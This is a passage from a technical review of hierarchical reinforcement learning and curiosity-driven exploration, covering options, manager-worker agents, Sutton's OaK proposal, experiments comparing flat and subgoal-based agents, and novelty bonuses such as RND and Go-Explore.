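Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing with o, and V(s′) is the value of choosing again. If continuing is worth 9.8 and the best available option is worth 10, U is 9.82 with β at 0.1, 9.9 with β at 0.5, and 10 with β at 1, so training raises β. If o is already the best option, both values are 10 and β makes no difference. An agent that always picks the best option therefore never gains return by lowering β, and may gain by raising it. Errors in the estimates also push β up, because they often make another option look slightly better than the current one.

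Reward can't prevent the second kind of collapse either. In a fully observed task, some flat policy is optimal, so a single option with a good enough policy earns as much as any combination of options. Training for return therefore gives the agent no reason to divide the task up.

The usual remedy is to penalize the agent for switching. In their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01, so that an option would continue unless choosing again looked better by more than that. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justify such a margin on the grounds that real agents have limited time to think. They subtract a penalty η each time the agent switches. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ at 0.99, that is η for options that last one step and about 0.11η for options that continue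 90% of the time. A large enough penalty would cause the opposite collapse, in which the agent never switches. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with one the agent learns for each state and option.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, raise a more basic doubt about Bacon and colleagues' option-critic. They question whether its improvement with more options is evidence for extended behaviour, as it had seemed to be. In the four-room world, adding options helped almost as much when Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after one step. Going from one option to eight cut the average journey to the goal from 963 steps to 122 with these one-step options, and to 117 with learned stopping rules.

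The real cause was a training fault. In about 59% of states, a typical option had settled on a wrong action early and stopped learning. Adding options didn't fix this, but it made it less likely that every option was wrong in the same state. With eight options, all of them were wrong in only 4% of states. When Liu and Jing made the agent take random actions 10% of the time during training, a single option needed just 36.5 steps.

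That finding concerns one algorithm, mostly in a small grid. In a version with sparse reward, learned stopping rules helped with two options but hurt with eight. Still, the finding shows how easily researchers comparing methods can credit subgoals with a benefit that has another cause.

### Managers and workers

In another family of designs, one network sets targets and a second tries to reach them. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, divided a maze into quarters, then divided each quarter again, with managers at each level. A manager could tell the level below to move to a neighbouring region or to search the current one. The lower level earned reward for carrying out the command, even if doing so didn't help with the overall task. It could therefore learn to follow commands before the managers had learned to give good ones.

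The designers chose the regions of the maze. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues instead let the manager set a direction in a representation that the system learns. The worker earns a bonus if the state moves in that direction over the next few steps.

HIRO, which Ofir Nachum, Shixiang Gu, Honglak Lee and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, uses the robot's own measurements instead. It works as follows:

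1. Every 10 steps, the manager outputs a desired change in the robot's state, such as "3 metres east and 1 metre north".
2. After each action, the system updates what remains of the target. If the robot has gone 1 metre east, the target becomes 2 metres east and 1 metre north.
3. The worker receives a reward equal to minus the distance still to go.
4. The manager receives the task reward that the robot collected over those 10 steps.

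The task reward trains the manager to choose subgoals, and the distance to each subgoal trains the worker to reach it. The manager sets a subgoal every 10 steps, so subgoals can't shrink to single actions the way options do in the option-critic. But the manager could still set useless subgoals.

HIRO also has to account for the worker improving during training. Early on, the manager might set a goal of 3 metres east, and the poorly trained worker might move the robot 1 metre north. Once the worker has improved, that record is misleading, because the same goal would now take the robot east. HIRO therefore rewrites old goals. It compares ten candidates, including the original goal and the actual change in position, and keeps the one that makes the recorded actions most likely under the current worker. In this example, the manager would probably learn from the record as if the goal had been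 1 metre north.

A system that works from camera images cannot directly measure a target such as "3 metres east". Director, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues' *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022), first learns a world model, a network that predicts how its compressed description of the scene will change. Another network summarises each description as a code of eight symbols with eight possible values each, which allows about 17 million targets. Every 8 steps, the manager network picks a code, the system translates it back into a full description, and the worker network earns reward for making the current description resemble it. The manager and worker both train on the world model's predictions. The manager's reward combines the task reward with a bonus for novelty. The world model can also turn a target back into an image, so people can see the worker's current target.

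Designers of these systems still choose how often the manager acts, what form a target takes and how to measure whether the worker has reached it. Lintunen and Machado also note that any method that finds its options through the task reward has no signal if rewards are very rare. Director's novelty bonus gives its manager something to learn from until it finds rewards.

### Sutton's OaK proposal

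Richard Sutton, who helped invent options, makes perhaps the strongest case that agents must set their own subgoals. He argues that the world is far more complex than any agent's mind, so designers can't anticipate every abstraction an agent will need. In a lecture at MIT, he showed a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next and said that "in no way are all possible sub-problems built in" (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026).

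His proposed architecture, OaK, is short for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps that the agent repeats for as long as it runs. A rattle shows how they fit together:

1. **Construct a feature.** The agent forms a new way to describe its situation, such as "the rattle is making a sound".
2. **Pose a subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making that feature occur.
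3. **Learn an option.** Through practice, it learns to pick up the rattle and shake it.
4. **Learn a model of the option.** It learns to predict what follows from using the option, such as a sound within a few seconds and a rattle in its hand.
5. **Plan with the model.** It can then treat "shake the rattle" as a single move when it works out how to get something else, such as a parent's attention.

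*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper that Sutton co-wrote, deals with how to pose the subtask. An option trained only to reach a feature may ignore the reward lost on the way, as when the delivery robot drains its battery getting to a doorway. In a reward-respecting subtask, the option maximises the ordinary reward along the way plus a bonus for having the feature when it stops. If using the battery reduces reward, the robot has a reason to save it. The paper demonstrates steps two to five one after another in a four-room world. It leaves running them all at once, and using deep networks, to future work.

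Sutton says OaK still lacks a way to build new features out of existing ones, which is the first of the five steps, and reliable continual learning, which every step requires. Neural networks that keep learning tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones. He told the MIT audience that partial solutions exist, but that the lack of a full one was the main reason he couldn't show OaK working at a large scale.

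In July 2026 Richard Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, as The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports. That month he gave a talk in Shanghai about letting the agent alone define its subproblems. According to Hu Hanyan (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he also said that OaK couldn't be built yet. Jin Yezi (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, quotes him as saying that he was still raising money and patents would have to protect some core techniques for a while. As of late 2026, he and Oak Lab seem to have released only talks, abstracts and interviews about OaK, and no paper that shows all five steps running together.

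Wayfarer comes close to the first three. It continually learns new features, turns them into subtasks and learns options for them. But it doesn't model its options or plan with them, and Lintunen and Machado name planning as future work. They also list keeping the network able to learn as an open problem, which fits Sutton's diagnosis.

Sutton's argument is strongest for an agent that has to cope with anything it might encounter over a long life, and weaker for one with a limited job, such as a warehouse robot. The robot may need only a few dozen subgoals, and its designers might be able to list them all. The baby example also doesn't show that an agent needs subgoals to do well at an assigned task, because the baby doesn't have one.

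### How much does the agent decide?

On the two-room grid, the doorway becomes a subgoal under graph partitioning, and the far corner becomes one under the eigenvector method. The agent finds the specific square itself, but the person who chose the method has already decided whether it will look for bottlenecks or the ends of long paths.

These choices give designers some control over what an agent can aim at. If the manager of a robot arm can set targets only as arm positions, it can't aim for "the lid is upside down", although the arm may still flip the lid by accident. With the option-critic, designers fix less in advance, but they still choose the number of options and the penalty for switching between them.

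The methods also differ in how closely a subgoal is tied to the task. HIRO's manager learns to set targets that lead to task reward. An eigenoption's target comes from the layout of the world before the agent knows of any task, so at first it is closer to a self-chosen goal. It becomes a subgoal only if the agent later uses the option to get something else. OaK's subtasks are similar because the agent poses them before it knows whether they will be useful, but the reward-respecting ones do take reward into account.

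Knowing the rule doesn't let designers predict the subgoals. Lintunen and Machado programmed Wayfarer to follow slow changes that it could influence, and their instructions did not mention a gun. They found out where the *Private Eye* option went by switching off its stopping rule and watching it run.

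## What is lost when subgoals are removed from learning and search?

Researchers can test what subgoals contribute by giving a flat agent a hierarchy's other advantages, such as better experience or a different training signal, and checking whether the hierarchical agent still performs better.

### Exploration by a simulated ant

Nachum and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2019 on a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". The robot had four tasks: walking to the end of a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle aside to reach a target, and two tasks that required pushing a small block to a target, one of them in a maze. Hierarchical agents, including HIRO with its manager and worker, performed well. Flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

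A manager might make training easier. Because it acts only every 10 steps, credit for a reward passes back through fewer decisions, and an instruction like "go 3 metres east" may be easier to connect with later success than a small turn of one joint. Or it might improve exploration, since a robot that heads for one place for 10 steps gets farther than one that changes direction at every step.

To test whether HIRO's advantage lay in how it trained or in the experience it collected, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside it. The shadow agent had no manager and no subgoals, but 30% of each training batch came from HIRO's attempts and the other 70% from its own. If HIRO's advantage lay in how it trained, the shadow agent should still have done worse. Instead, it did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor.

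The shadow agent did need a different training target, the multi-step return. An ordinary value update takes the reward from one step and adds the estimated value of the next state. A multi-step update adds up the rewards from n steps before it relies on an estimate:

target = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n−1} + γⁿV(s_{t+n})

A manager that acts every 10 steps automatically learns from multi-step returns, but a flat agent can use them too. The shadow agent did best with three-step returns (n = 3). A flat agent that used multi-step returns but learned only from its own experience still made almost no progress, so these returns weren't enough by themselves.

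The shadow agent had a hierarchical agent to explore for it, so the next step was to get good exploration without one. Nachum and colleagues tried two methods:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains two policies on a shared pool of experience. One maximises the task reward. The other practises reaching target positions that the program draws at random. At regular intervals, the program picks which policy controls the robot for the next stretch, choosing the reward policy 80% of the time.
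- **Switching Ensemble** trains five policies, all on the task reward, and gives control to a randomly chosen one for each stretch. None of them has a target position.

Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchical agents on every task except pushing the block in the maze, and Switching Ensemble matched them on all but the task with the obstacle. Both methods usually did better when they kept the same policy for several steps than when they switched policies at every step.

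On three of the four tasks, a method without any goals did as well as the hierarchy. On the obstacle task, the flat method that kept up with the hierarchy still practised reaching goals. Like the extra training goals in the lid experiment, these goals were random, so they weren't subgoals. They weren't quite self-chosen either, since a fixed random process supplied them. These tasks seem to have hardly needed a manager to choose good subgoals, but at least one seems to have benefited from practice at reaching goals.

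The two methods are flat in that no policy directs another, but each still uses several policies, and performance fell when Nachum and colleagues merged these into one network with several outputs. The researchers also defined the agents' goals as positions on the ground. Practising reaching random positions is useful when the task involves moving around, but a designer had to know that. The study covered a few hierarchical designs and did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks.

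### When there is no exploration to improve

Better exploration can't explain every success of hierarchical agents. As Zhou and Kao point out, an agent in offline reinforcement learning doesn't explore at all. Yet in a large ant maze, HIQL, which proposes subgoals while it acts, succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat method that learns values the same way.

One reason is that good and bad actions have almost the same value when the goal is far away. Suppose the agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal. The difference in value between being d and d + 1 steps away is γ^d, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, that is about 0.90 for a goal 10 steps away and 0.007 for one 500 steps away. A value function with errors of 0.05 could distinguish a good step from a wasted one at 10 steps, but not at 500. HIQL's lower level only has to compare actions for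 a nearby subgoal. Its higher level compares states many steps apart, whose values differ by more.

Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by building a flat policy that used subgoals only to score actions during training. It reached 55%, so clearer scores explained only part of the gap. They trace much of the rest to the recordings, in which a robot's action at a given moment was usually a sensible way to get where it was a few steps later, but seldom the best way to get to a distant place. HIQL trains its lower level on nearby goals, so most of its examples are good ones.

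SAW, their flat method that takes its training subgoals from the recordings, uses both effects. It first trains a policy only on nearby goals, then trains the final flat policy to act as that policy would when heading for a well-placed intermediate state. With exact measurements of the robot's state, SAW and HIQL scored within about three percentage points of each other in the medium and large mazes, both for the ant and for a simulated humanoid. SAW led by much more in the large maze when the robot was a simple moving point (85% against 58%) or when the ant had only camera images (82% against 53%). With exact measurements, it also led in the giant mazes, by 73% to 65% for the ant and by 35% to 12% for the humanoid, whose runs can take 3,000 steps.

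In this comparison, SAW, which generates no subgoals while acting, did better than HIQL, which does. Zhou and Kao think the subgoal generator limits HIQL's performance. Predicting every detail of a future humanoid pose is hard, so HIQL predicts a compressed description, which can leave out details that the lower level needs. SAW avoids this problem by using real intermediate states from the data, though it still needs them during training.

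Hierarchy looks less useful in other results from the same study. When the ant saw the giant maze only through camera images, SAW scored 10% and HIQL 6%. Contrastive reinforcement learning, a flat method that learns to distinguish states that came later in a recording from states drawn at random, scored 47%. With a robot arm and a single cube, HIQL scored 15%, while two ordinary flat methods scored 53% and 68%. Removing subgoals can also remove a source of errors, which on some tasks seems to matter more than any benefit the subgoals provide.

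### A billion steps of robot data

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flat agents would catch up given enough data and big enough networks. It used four simulated robot tasks. In one, an arm rearranges eight cubes. Two others use Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours, with 20 and 24 buttons respectively. In the fourth, a humanoid crosses a giant maze. For each task, the researchers generated up to a billion steps of recorded behaviour, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed some other difficulties by giving the agents exact positions instead of images and leaving out test goals that might require skills missing from the data.

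None of the four standard flat methods tested solved all four tasks, and their performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. All four scored zero on the task with eight cubes. They generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the length of the tasks was the obstacle. Making the networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved performance on some tasks, but the methods still didn't master them, even after eight days of training. Changing the architecture, learning rate, batch size and length of training didn't fix the poor performance across the four tasks either.

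Park and colleagues argue that long horizons cause two separate problems. The first is that errors can build up when an agent learns values, because a one-step update copies part of the error in the next state's estimate. On a combination lock with 4,096 states, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 estimates to reach the start. With 64-step returns, it passes through 64. They compared one-step and 64-step agents on locks of increasing length, using data that covered every state equally so that neither agent had to explore. The one-step agent's performance fell faster as the lock grew, and its value errors were much larger. Neither agent used subgoals, so multi-step returns can reduce this first problem without them.

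The second problem would remain even if the value estimates were perfect. A flat policy network has to learn the right action for every combination of current state and distant goal, and in a large maze the right first step may depend on the whole layout. A hierarchy splits this into the simpler jobs of finding a state further along the route and finding an action that leads to it.

To address both problems, Park and colleagues built SHARSA. It works through these steps each time it picks an action:

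1. One network proposes 32 subgoals. It has learned from the recordings to predict what the situation will be 50 steps later, or 25 in the button puzzles.
2. A value function Q estimates how well things will go if the agent passes through each proposed subgoal on its way to the final goal. It learns these estimates from multi-step returns.
3. The agent keeps the subgoal with the highest estimate. If s is the current state, g the final goal and w_1 to w_32 the proposals, the subgoal is the w_i that maximises Q(s, w_i, g).
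4. A second network picks the action. It has learned to imitate what the recorded robot did when it was about to reach such a state.

Many methods would instead start from one proposed subgoal and repeatedly adjust it to raise its value. But a button is either on or off, so a slightly adjusted button may not correspond to any real state. Park and colleagues tried two methods of this kind, and both did worse, especially on the button puzzles. Choosing among samples also keeps the subgoals close to situations that occurred in the data.

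The table gives average success rates in percent. The agents trained for a billion steps on the first three tasks and for 100 million steps on the maze.

| Task | Flat imitation | Imitation with subgoals | One-step flat RL | Multi-step flat RL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 20 buttons | 0 | 5 | 16 | 71 | 96 |
| 24 buttons | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 71 |
| Humanoid maze | 6 | 27 | 36 | 91 | 53 |

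The two columns for flat reinforcement learning (RL) show the gain from multi-step returns, since the methods are otherwise nearly identical. In the maze, this change brought the flat agent to 91%, well ahead of SHARSA. A version of SHARSA that also sampled 32 actions and kept the best reached 68%. On the 20-button puzzle, multi-step returns raised the flat agent from 16% to 71%.

They did not help on the eight-cube task. The best evidence for subgoals there comes from the two imitation methods, which copy recorded behaviour without using rewards. The flat one scored zero, while the one with a subgoal-setting policy scored 27%. Every method that scored above zero on this task had such a policy, including HIQL, which scored 22%.

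The contribution of subgoals is harder to isolate on the button puzzles. SHARSA beat the multi-step flat agent by 25 points on one puzzle and 35 on the other, but some of that lead may come from its different way of improving its policy, which is to sample proposals and keep the best. Subgoals helped little without better value estimates, since imitation with subgoals scored about 5% on the two puzzles and HIQL scored 10%.

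No method mastered all four tasks. SHARSA's 21% average success rate on the cube task came almost entirely from one of the five test goals, which it reached 99% of the time. It reached the other four 6%, 1%, 0% and 0% of the time. It averaged 36% with only 100 million steps of data, so the extra data made it worse. A subgoal-setting policy raised the agents' success rate on this task above zero but left most of the problem unsolved.

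### Choosing action sequences instead

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents MAC, an agent that shortens the horizon without subgoals by choosing several actions at once. MAC also learns a model of its environment, so it can practise on experience simulated by that model.

A model that predicts one step at a time builds each prediction on the last, so its errors accumulate. MAC's model instead takes a sequence of actions, called a "chunk", and predicts the state at the end of it. With chunks of 10 actions, predicting 100 steps ahead would take 10 predictions instead of 100. MAC can therefore predict far ahead and use long multi-step returns with less accumulated error.

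MAC picks its chunks much as SHARSA picks subgoals. A network that imitates the recordings proposes several chunks, a value function scores them, and the agent keeps the best. But SHARSA picks a state for the lower level to reach, whereas MAC picks only a list of actions. During training, the model predicts where those actions will lead, and the agent doesn't then try to reach the predicted state. A chunk is like the earlier option "move left for ten steps", which has no subgoal.

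On datasets of up to 100 million steps, MAC did better than other offline model-based agents, particularly on long tasks. Its designers also say that it often beat earlier model-free methods on long robot-arm tasks. This makes action chunks a serious candidate to replace subgoals, since they shorten both the chain of value estimates and the sequence of decisions. But an agent that carries out a whole chunk before looking again can't respond when a cube slips. A worker with a subgoal can check its surroundings after every action and still head for the same place.

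### Subgoals in search

The agents discussed so far mostly act directly from a trained policy, but a puzzle solver can search through many possible moves before committing to any. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) compares searches with and without subgoals on Rubik's Cube, Sokoban, sliding-tile puzzles and proofs of mathematical inequalities.

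An ordinary search keeps a tree of states it has reached. It picks a promising state, tries the few moves that a trained policy ranks highest, scores each resulting state with a value function, and repeats. A subgoal search extends its tree several moves at a time. One network proposes states to reach, a second looks for moves that reach them, and the value function scores only the proposed states, not those along the way. The networks learned from about 500,000 solutions per puzzle, and both searches used the same value function.

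The comparison also counted every state that a search visited, whereas some earlier work had counted only the subgoals. A search that makes ten jumps of eight moves visits 80 states, but counting only the subgoals gives 10. Zawalski and colleagues gave each method the same total budget and measured how many puzzles it solved.

Whether subgoals helped depended heavily on the training data. Subgoal search did much better when the training solutions came from several different solving programs, four for Rubik's Cube and two for sliding-tile puzzles. The gap disappeared when all the solutions came from one source. On Rubik's Cube, this was true both for a beginner's method with long solutions and for solutions made by scrambling a solved cube and reversing the moves.

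Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to the value function, which learns to estimate how many moves remain. Suppose one program would solve a cube in 25 moves and another would take 200. A network trained on both gets conflicting targets, and its estimates may rise and fall along a correct solution. A step-by-step search relies on those estimates at every move, so it may abandon the right path because the next state looks slightly worse, then waste its search budget elsewhere. Over a jump of eight moves, real progress is more likely to be larger than the errors in the estimates.

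They tested this by adding random noise to the value estimates. As the noise increased, best-first search, a step-by-step method, went from solving nearly every puzzle to none. The performance of the most robust subgoal method, AdaSubS, which mixes jumps of different lengths, barely changed. The noise didn't affect the network that proposed its subgoals, so AdaSubS could still move in sensible directions when the value function was nearly useless.

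They also derived a formula for a search's expected progress. They assumed that each candidate lands anywhere from k steps closer to the goal to k steps farther from it, and that the search keeps the candidate with the best estimate. With three candidates and perfect estimates, the search gains half a step per action on average, whatever k is. If the estimates can be wrong by up to 20 steps in either direction, a search over single actions gains 0.025 steps per action, while a search with eight-step subgoals gains 0.175, seven times as much.

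The formula doesn't require the candidates to be subgoals. A search over eight-move sequences would gain as much if its candidates were equally good. But a Rubik's Cube has about 430 million sequences of eight quarter-turns, and most aren't useful, so the search would need a network to propose promising ones. MAC does something similar for robot actions. Zawalski and colleagues' step-by-step methods used a network to rank single moves but had none to propose whole sequences.

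Subgoal search also worked better when there were many actions to choose from. In one test, the researchers gave the solver 100 copies of every Rubik's Cube move. Success rates for all the step-by-step methods dropped sharply, in some cases below 35%, while subgoal search was almost unaffected. A step-by-step search tries only the top few moves, and with so many copies those may all be the same move. It could avoid exact copies by skipping any move that leads to a state it has already seen, but that would help less in inequality proving, where many actions are similar but not identical. Subgoal search had a clear advantage there.

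In Sokoban, dead ends made up 13.7% to 22% of the search for step-by-step methods, compared with 12.7% for the subgoal method with four-step jumps, 10% for the one with eight-step jumps, and 8.9% for AdaSubS. A*, the best step-by-step method, was only one percentage point behind the four-step subgoal method. A* accounts for a state's depth in the search tree, which stops it from searching too long in one bad region.

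Making subgoals longer can hurt performance. On Sokoban levels with unfamiliar layouts, subgoal search generally kept its lead, but performance collapsed when the jumps were twice as long. A network that predicts far ahead in an unfamiliar level may propose states that the solver can't reach, which can't happen when the solver picks a single move from a list of legal ones. The results may not carry over to a robot that has to discover for itself what its actions do, because all four domains have exact rules that let a solver try moves without risk, and the networks learned from existing solutions.

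### Which benefits have substitutes?

Subgoals are easiest to replace when they are used for exploration or for learning from distant rewards. On the ant tasks, flat policies that took turns explored about as well as a hierarchy, though neither version worked on every task. Multi-step returns accounted for much of the improvement on the 20-button puzzle and were enough to beat SHARSA in the humanoid maze. In search, better value estimates can largely replace subgoals. One way to get better estimates is to learn from solutions that all come from a single source, but this isn't possible when the agent has to learn from whatever data exist, such as recordings from many different robots or people.

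The ability to propose a useful state some way ahead has proved harder to replace. With SAW, an agent can sometimes use such states in training and then act without them, but the evidence comes mainly from mazes. On tasks with three cubes, the most that Zhou and Kao tried, SAW succeeded 4% of the time, no more than the best of the ordinary flat methods. HIQL succeeded only 3% of the time, so its subgoals weren't helping much at that scale either.

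In Park, Frans and colleagues' experiments with eight cubes, only agents with a subgoal-setting policy succeeded. That doesn't prove the task requires one, because their flat methods chose one action at a time and didn't learn from nearby recorded states as SAW does. A stronger test would give SAW and MAC the same billion steps and eight cubes. The matching test for search would run a solver that proposes sequences of moves as carefully as AdaSubS proposes states, on the mixed data where subgoals had their largest advantage.

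## Do curiosity and self-chosen practice goals make agents more capable?

Researchers have built agents that prepare for tasks they have not yet been given, or look for rewards they have never found. Some use curiosity, which adds an intrinsic reward but no target. Others choose their own goals to practise, often the ones on which they are improving fastest.

Practice driven by curiosity or self-chosen goals may make an agent more capable than no practice. But we can't credit the improvement to the agent's own choice of goals without knowing whether random or human-written goals would have worked as well.

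### Rewarding novelty

In a small world, a program can count the agent's visits to each state and add a bonus of 1/√n to the reward on the nth visit. The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, so it encourages the agent to seek unfamiliar states, much as optimism does in R-MAX. But camera images and game screens rarely repeat exactly, so nearly every count would be 1.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has seen, learning to output the same list. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

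i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the target gives (0.2, 0.7) for a new room and the predictor gives (0.5, 0.3). The bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After many visits the predictor might give (0.2, 0.6), and the bonus falls to 0.01. The target's outputs have no meaning of their own and only give the predictor something to learn, so that its error shows how familiar a screen is.

The best-known test is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player collects keys and avoids traps in a maze of rooms. Random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Burda and colleagues compared three agents on this and five other hard games: one with no bonus, one with the random network distillation (RND) bonus, and one with an older bonus for failing to predict what happens next.

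| Game | No bonus | RND bonus | Bonus for failed predictions | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The RND curiosity bonus made a large difference on three games and little or none on the other three. Even an agent that never saw the game score found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had a reason to collect keys without seeing the score, because it needed them to reach new rooms.

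The agent rarely finished that level, however. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has four keys and six doors. Each key opens any door but works only once, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too weak to encourage this. A bonus for new screens encourages opening the easier doors, but a player with the subgoal "keep two keys for the end" would have a reason to leave them shut.

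The benefit of curiosity also depends on the rest of the agent. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) changed only the bonus and kept the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, which differs from the one Burda and colleagues used. None of the bonuses significantly improved performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* or the other hard games. On easier games, the bonuses could lower the score and sometimes did worse than taking a random action now and then.

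### The noisy television

The agent with the older bonus scored 400 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, far below the agent with no bonus. It had settled into walking back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room can't tell whether its next step will take it into the next one. Its predictions kept failing there, so it kept collecting the bonus.

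If an agent earns reward whenever it fails to predict what comes next, it can earn reward forever by watching random static on a screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

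RND avoids part of the problem because its predictor doesn't have to predict the future, only the target's output, which is fixed for any given screen. But a television that keeps showing new images remains unfamiliar. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), RND agents could carry a television around a maze, and they earned the largest bonuses by watching it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a randomly changing number to one room of a four-room maze. An RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent that explored with a single fixed goal, the method from the lid experiment. In this small maze, the distraction lowered the success rate by only about 11% for RND and 8% for the single-goal agent.

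Another remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error. The agent earns 0.6 if its error in a new room drops from 1.0 to 0.4, but nothing if its error on static stays at 1.0. Burda and colleagues note that such methods tend to need a lot of computation, which is one reason they chose a simpler bonus. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) compares learning progress with another method designed to resist noise. That method eventually stopped rewarding random changes, but this took about 400 steps, and until then its bonus could favour them.

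An agent that picks its own goals can fall into a similar trap. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that sets itself the goal of changing the colour of the sky. If the agent prefers goals it has never reached, it could practise this one indefinitely.

### Returning before exploring

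*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) attributes the failures of earlier exploration methods to two other faults. An agent can lose track of a promising place, or it can take so many random actions on the way back that it never arrives. The paper's algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route it has found to each. It picks a place, returns there without exploring on the way, takes 100 mostly random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each game screen to a coarse picture and treats matching pictures as the same place.

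Go-Explore picks these places as targets using fixed rules that favour promising ones, and doesn't measure learning progress. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, its final policy averaged 43,791 points, against 11,618 for the best earlier method tested under comparable conditions. When Ecoffet and colleagues replaced the coarse pictures with features they had chosen, such as the room number and the keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The agent still found its own places to explore from, but human guidance about what counted as a new place multiplied its score by about 40.

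A robot-arm experiment compared Go-Explore with curiosity more directly. The arm had to put an object on a chosen shelf, and it earned a reward only when it succeeded. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus and the same definition of novelty found none, even with 50 times as much experience. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

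Go-Explore had another advantage in that test because it returned to old places by restoring a saved simulator state, which a real robot can't do. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore built a version for *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!* that trains a goal-conditioned policy to return to old places by acting in the game. With the human-chosen features, it averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. After the policy returned to a place, giving it further goals eventually uncovered more than four times as many new places as taking random actions did.

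For a single game, a human can also do this exploring for the agent by recording one successful playthrough. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* starts each practice attempt from a selected point in such a recording, so the agent never has to find the route itself. Go-Explore trains its final policy with a modified version of the same method, using routes it discovered.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

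One recording won't help an agent that has to learn thousands of different things. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studies how such an agent should divide its practice. Its agent is a small language model with 25,000 goals in Little-Zoo, a text world where it can pick things up, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. Each goal pairs an instruction with a starting scene, and 80% of the goals are impossible because the scene lacks something the instruction requires. Only 0.1% of the goals involve growing a carnivore.

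An agent that picked goals uniformly at random would spend about 500 of its 500,000 practice attempts on carnivores and about 400,000 on impossible goals. MAGELLAN instead favours goals with high absolute learning progress:

ALP(g) = |C_t(g) − C_{t−N}(g)|

C_t(g) is the current estimate of the chance of achieving goal g, and C_{t−N}(g) is the estimate from N updates earlier. A goal whose success rate has risen from 20% to 50% scores 0.3, while one whose rate has stayed at 0% or 95% scores 0. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a skill the agent is losing also scores highly and gets more practice.

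Estimating C for thousands of goals is difficult without constantly testing each one. MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict success from the wording of the goal and scene, so a result on one goal also changes its estimates for similar goals. Gaven and colleagues compared this method with choosing goals at random, tracking each goal separately, and tracking expert-defined groups of goals. Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category.

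The expert groups worked faster still. Each method makes some choices at random, and the expert method did this by picking a random group. Because all the impossible goals were in one of the five groups, four in five random picks led to an achievable goal, compared with one in five for MAGELLAN. But someone had to sort the goals first, including deciding which were impossible, and Gaven and colleagues say the expert method would have failed completely without that.

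MAGELLAN only chooses from a list of goals that people supplied. Its advantage over random choice is therefore evidence that it helps an agent to choose what it practises, but doesn't show whether the agent also needs to invent its goals.

### A self-written curriculum in Minecraft

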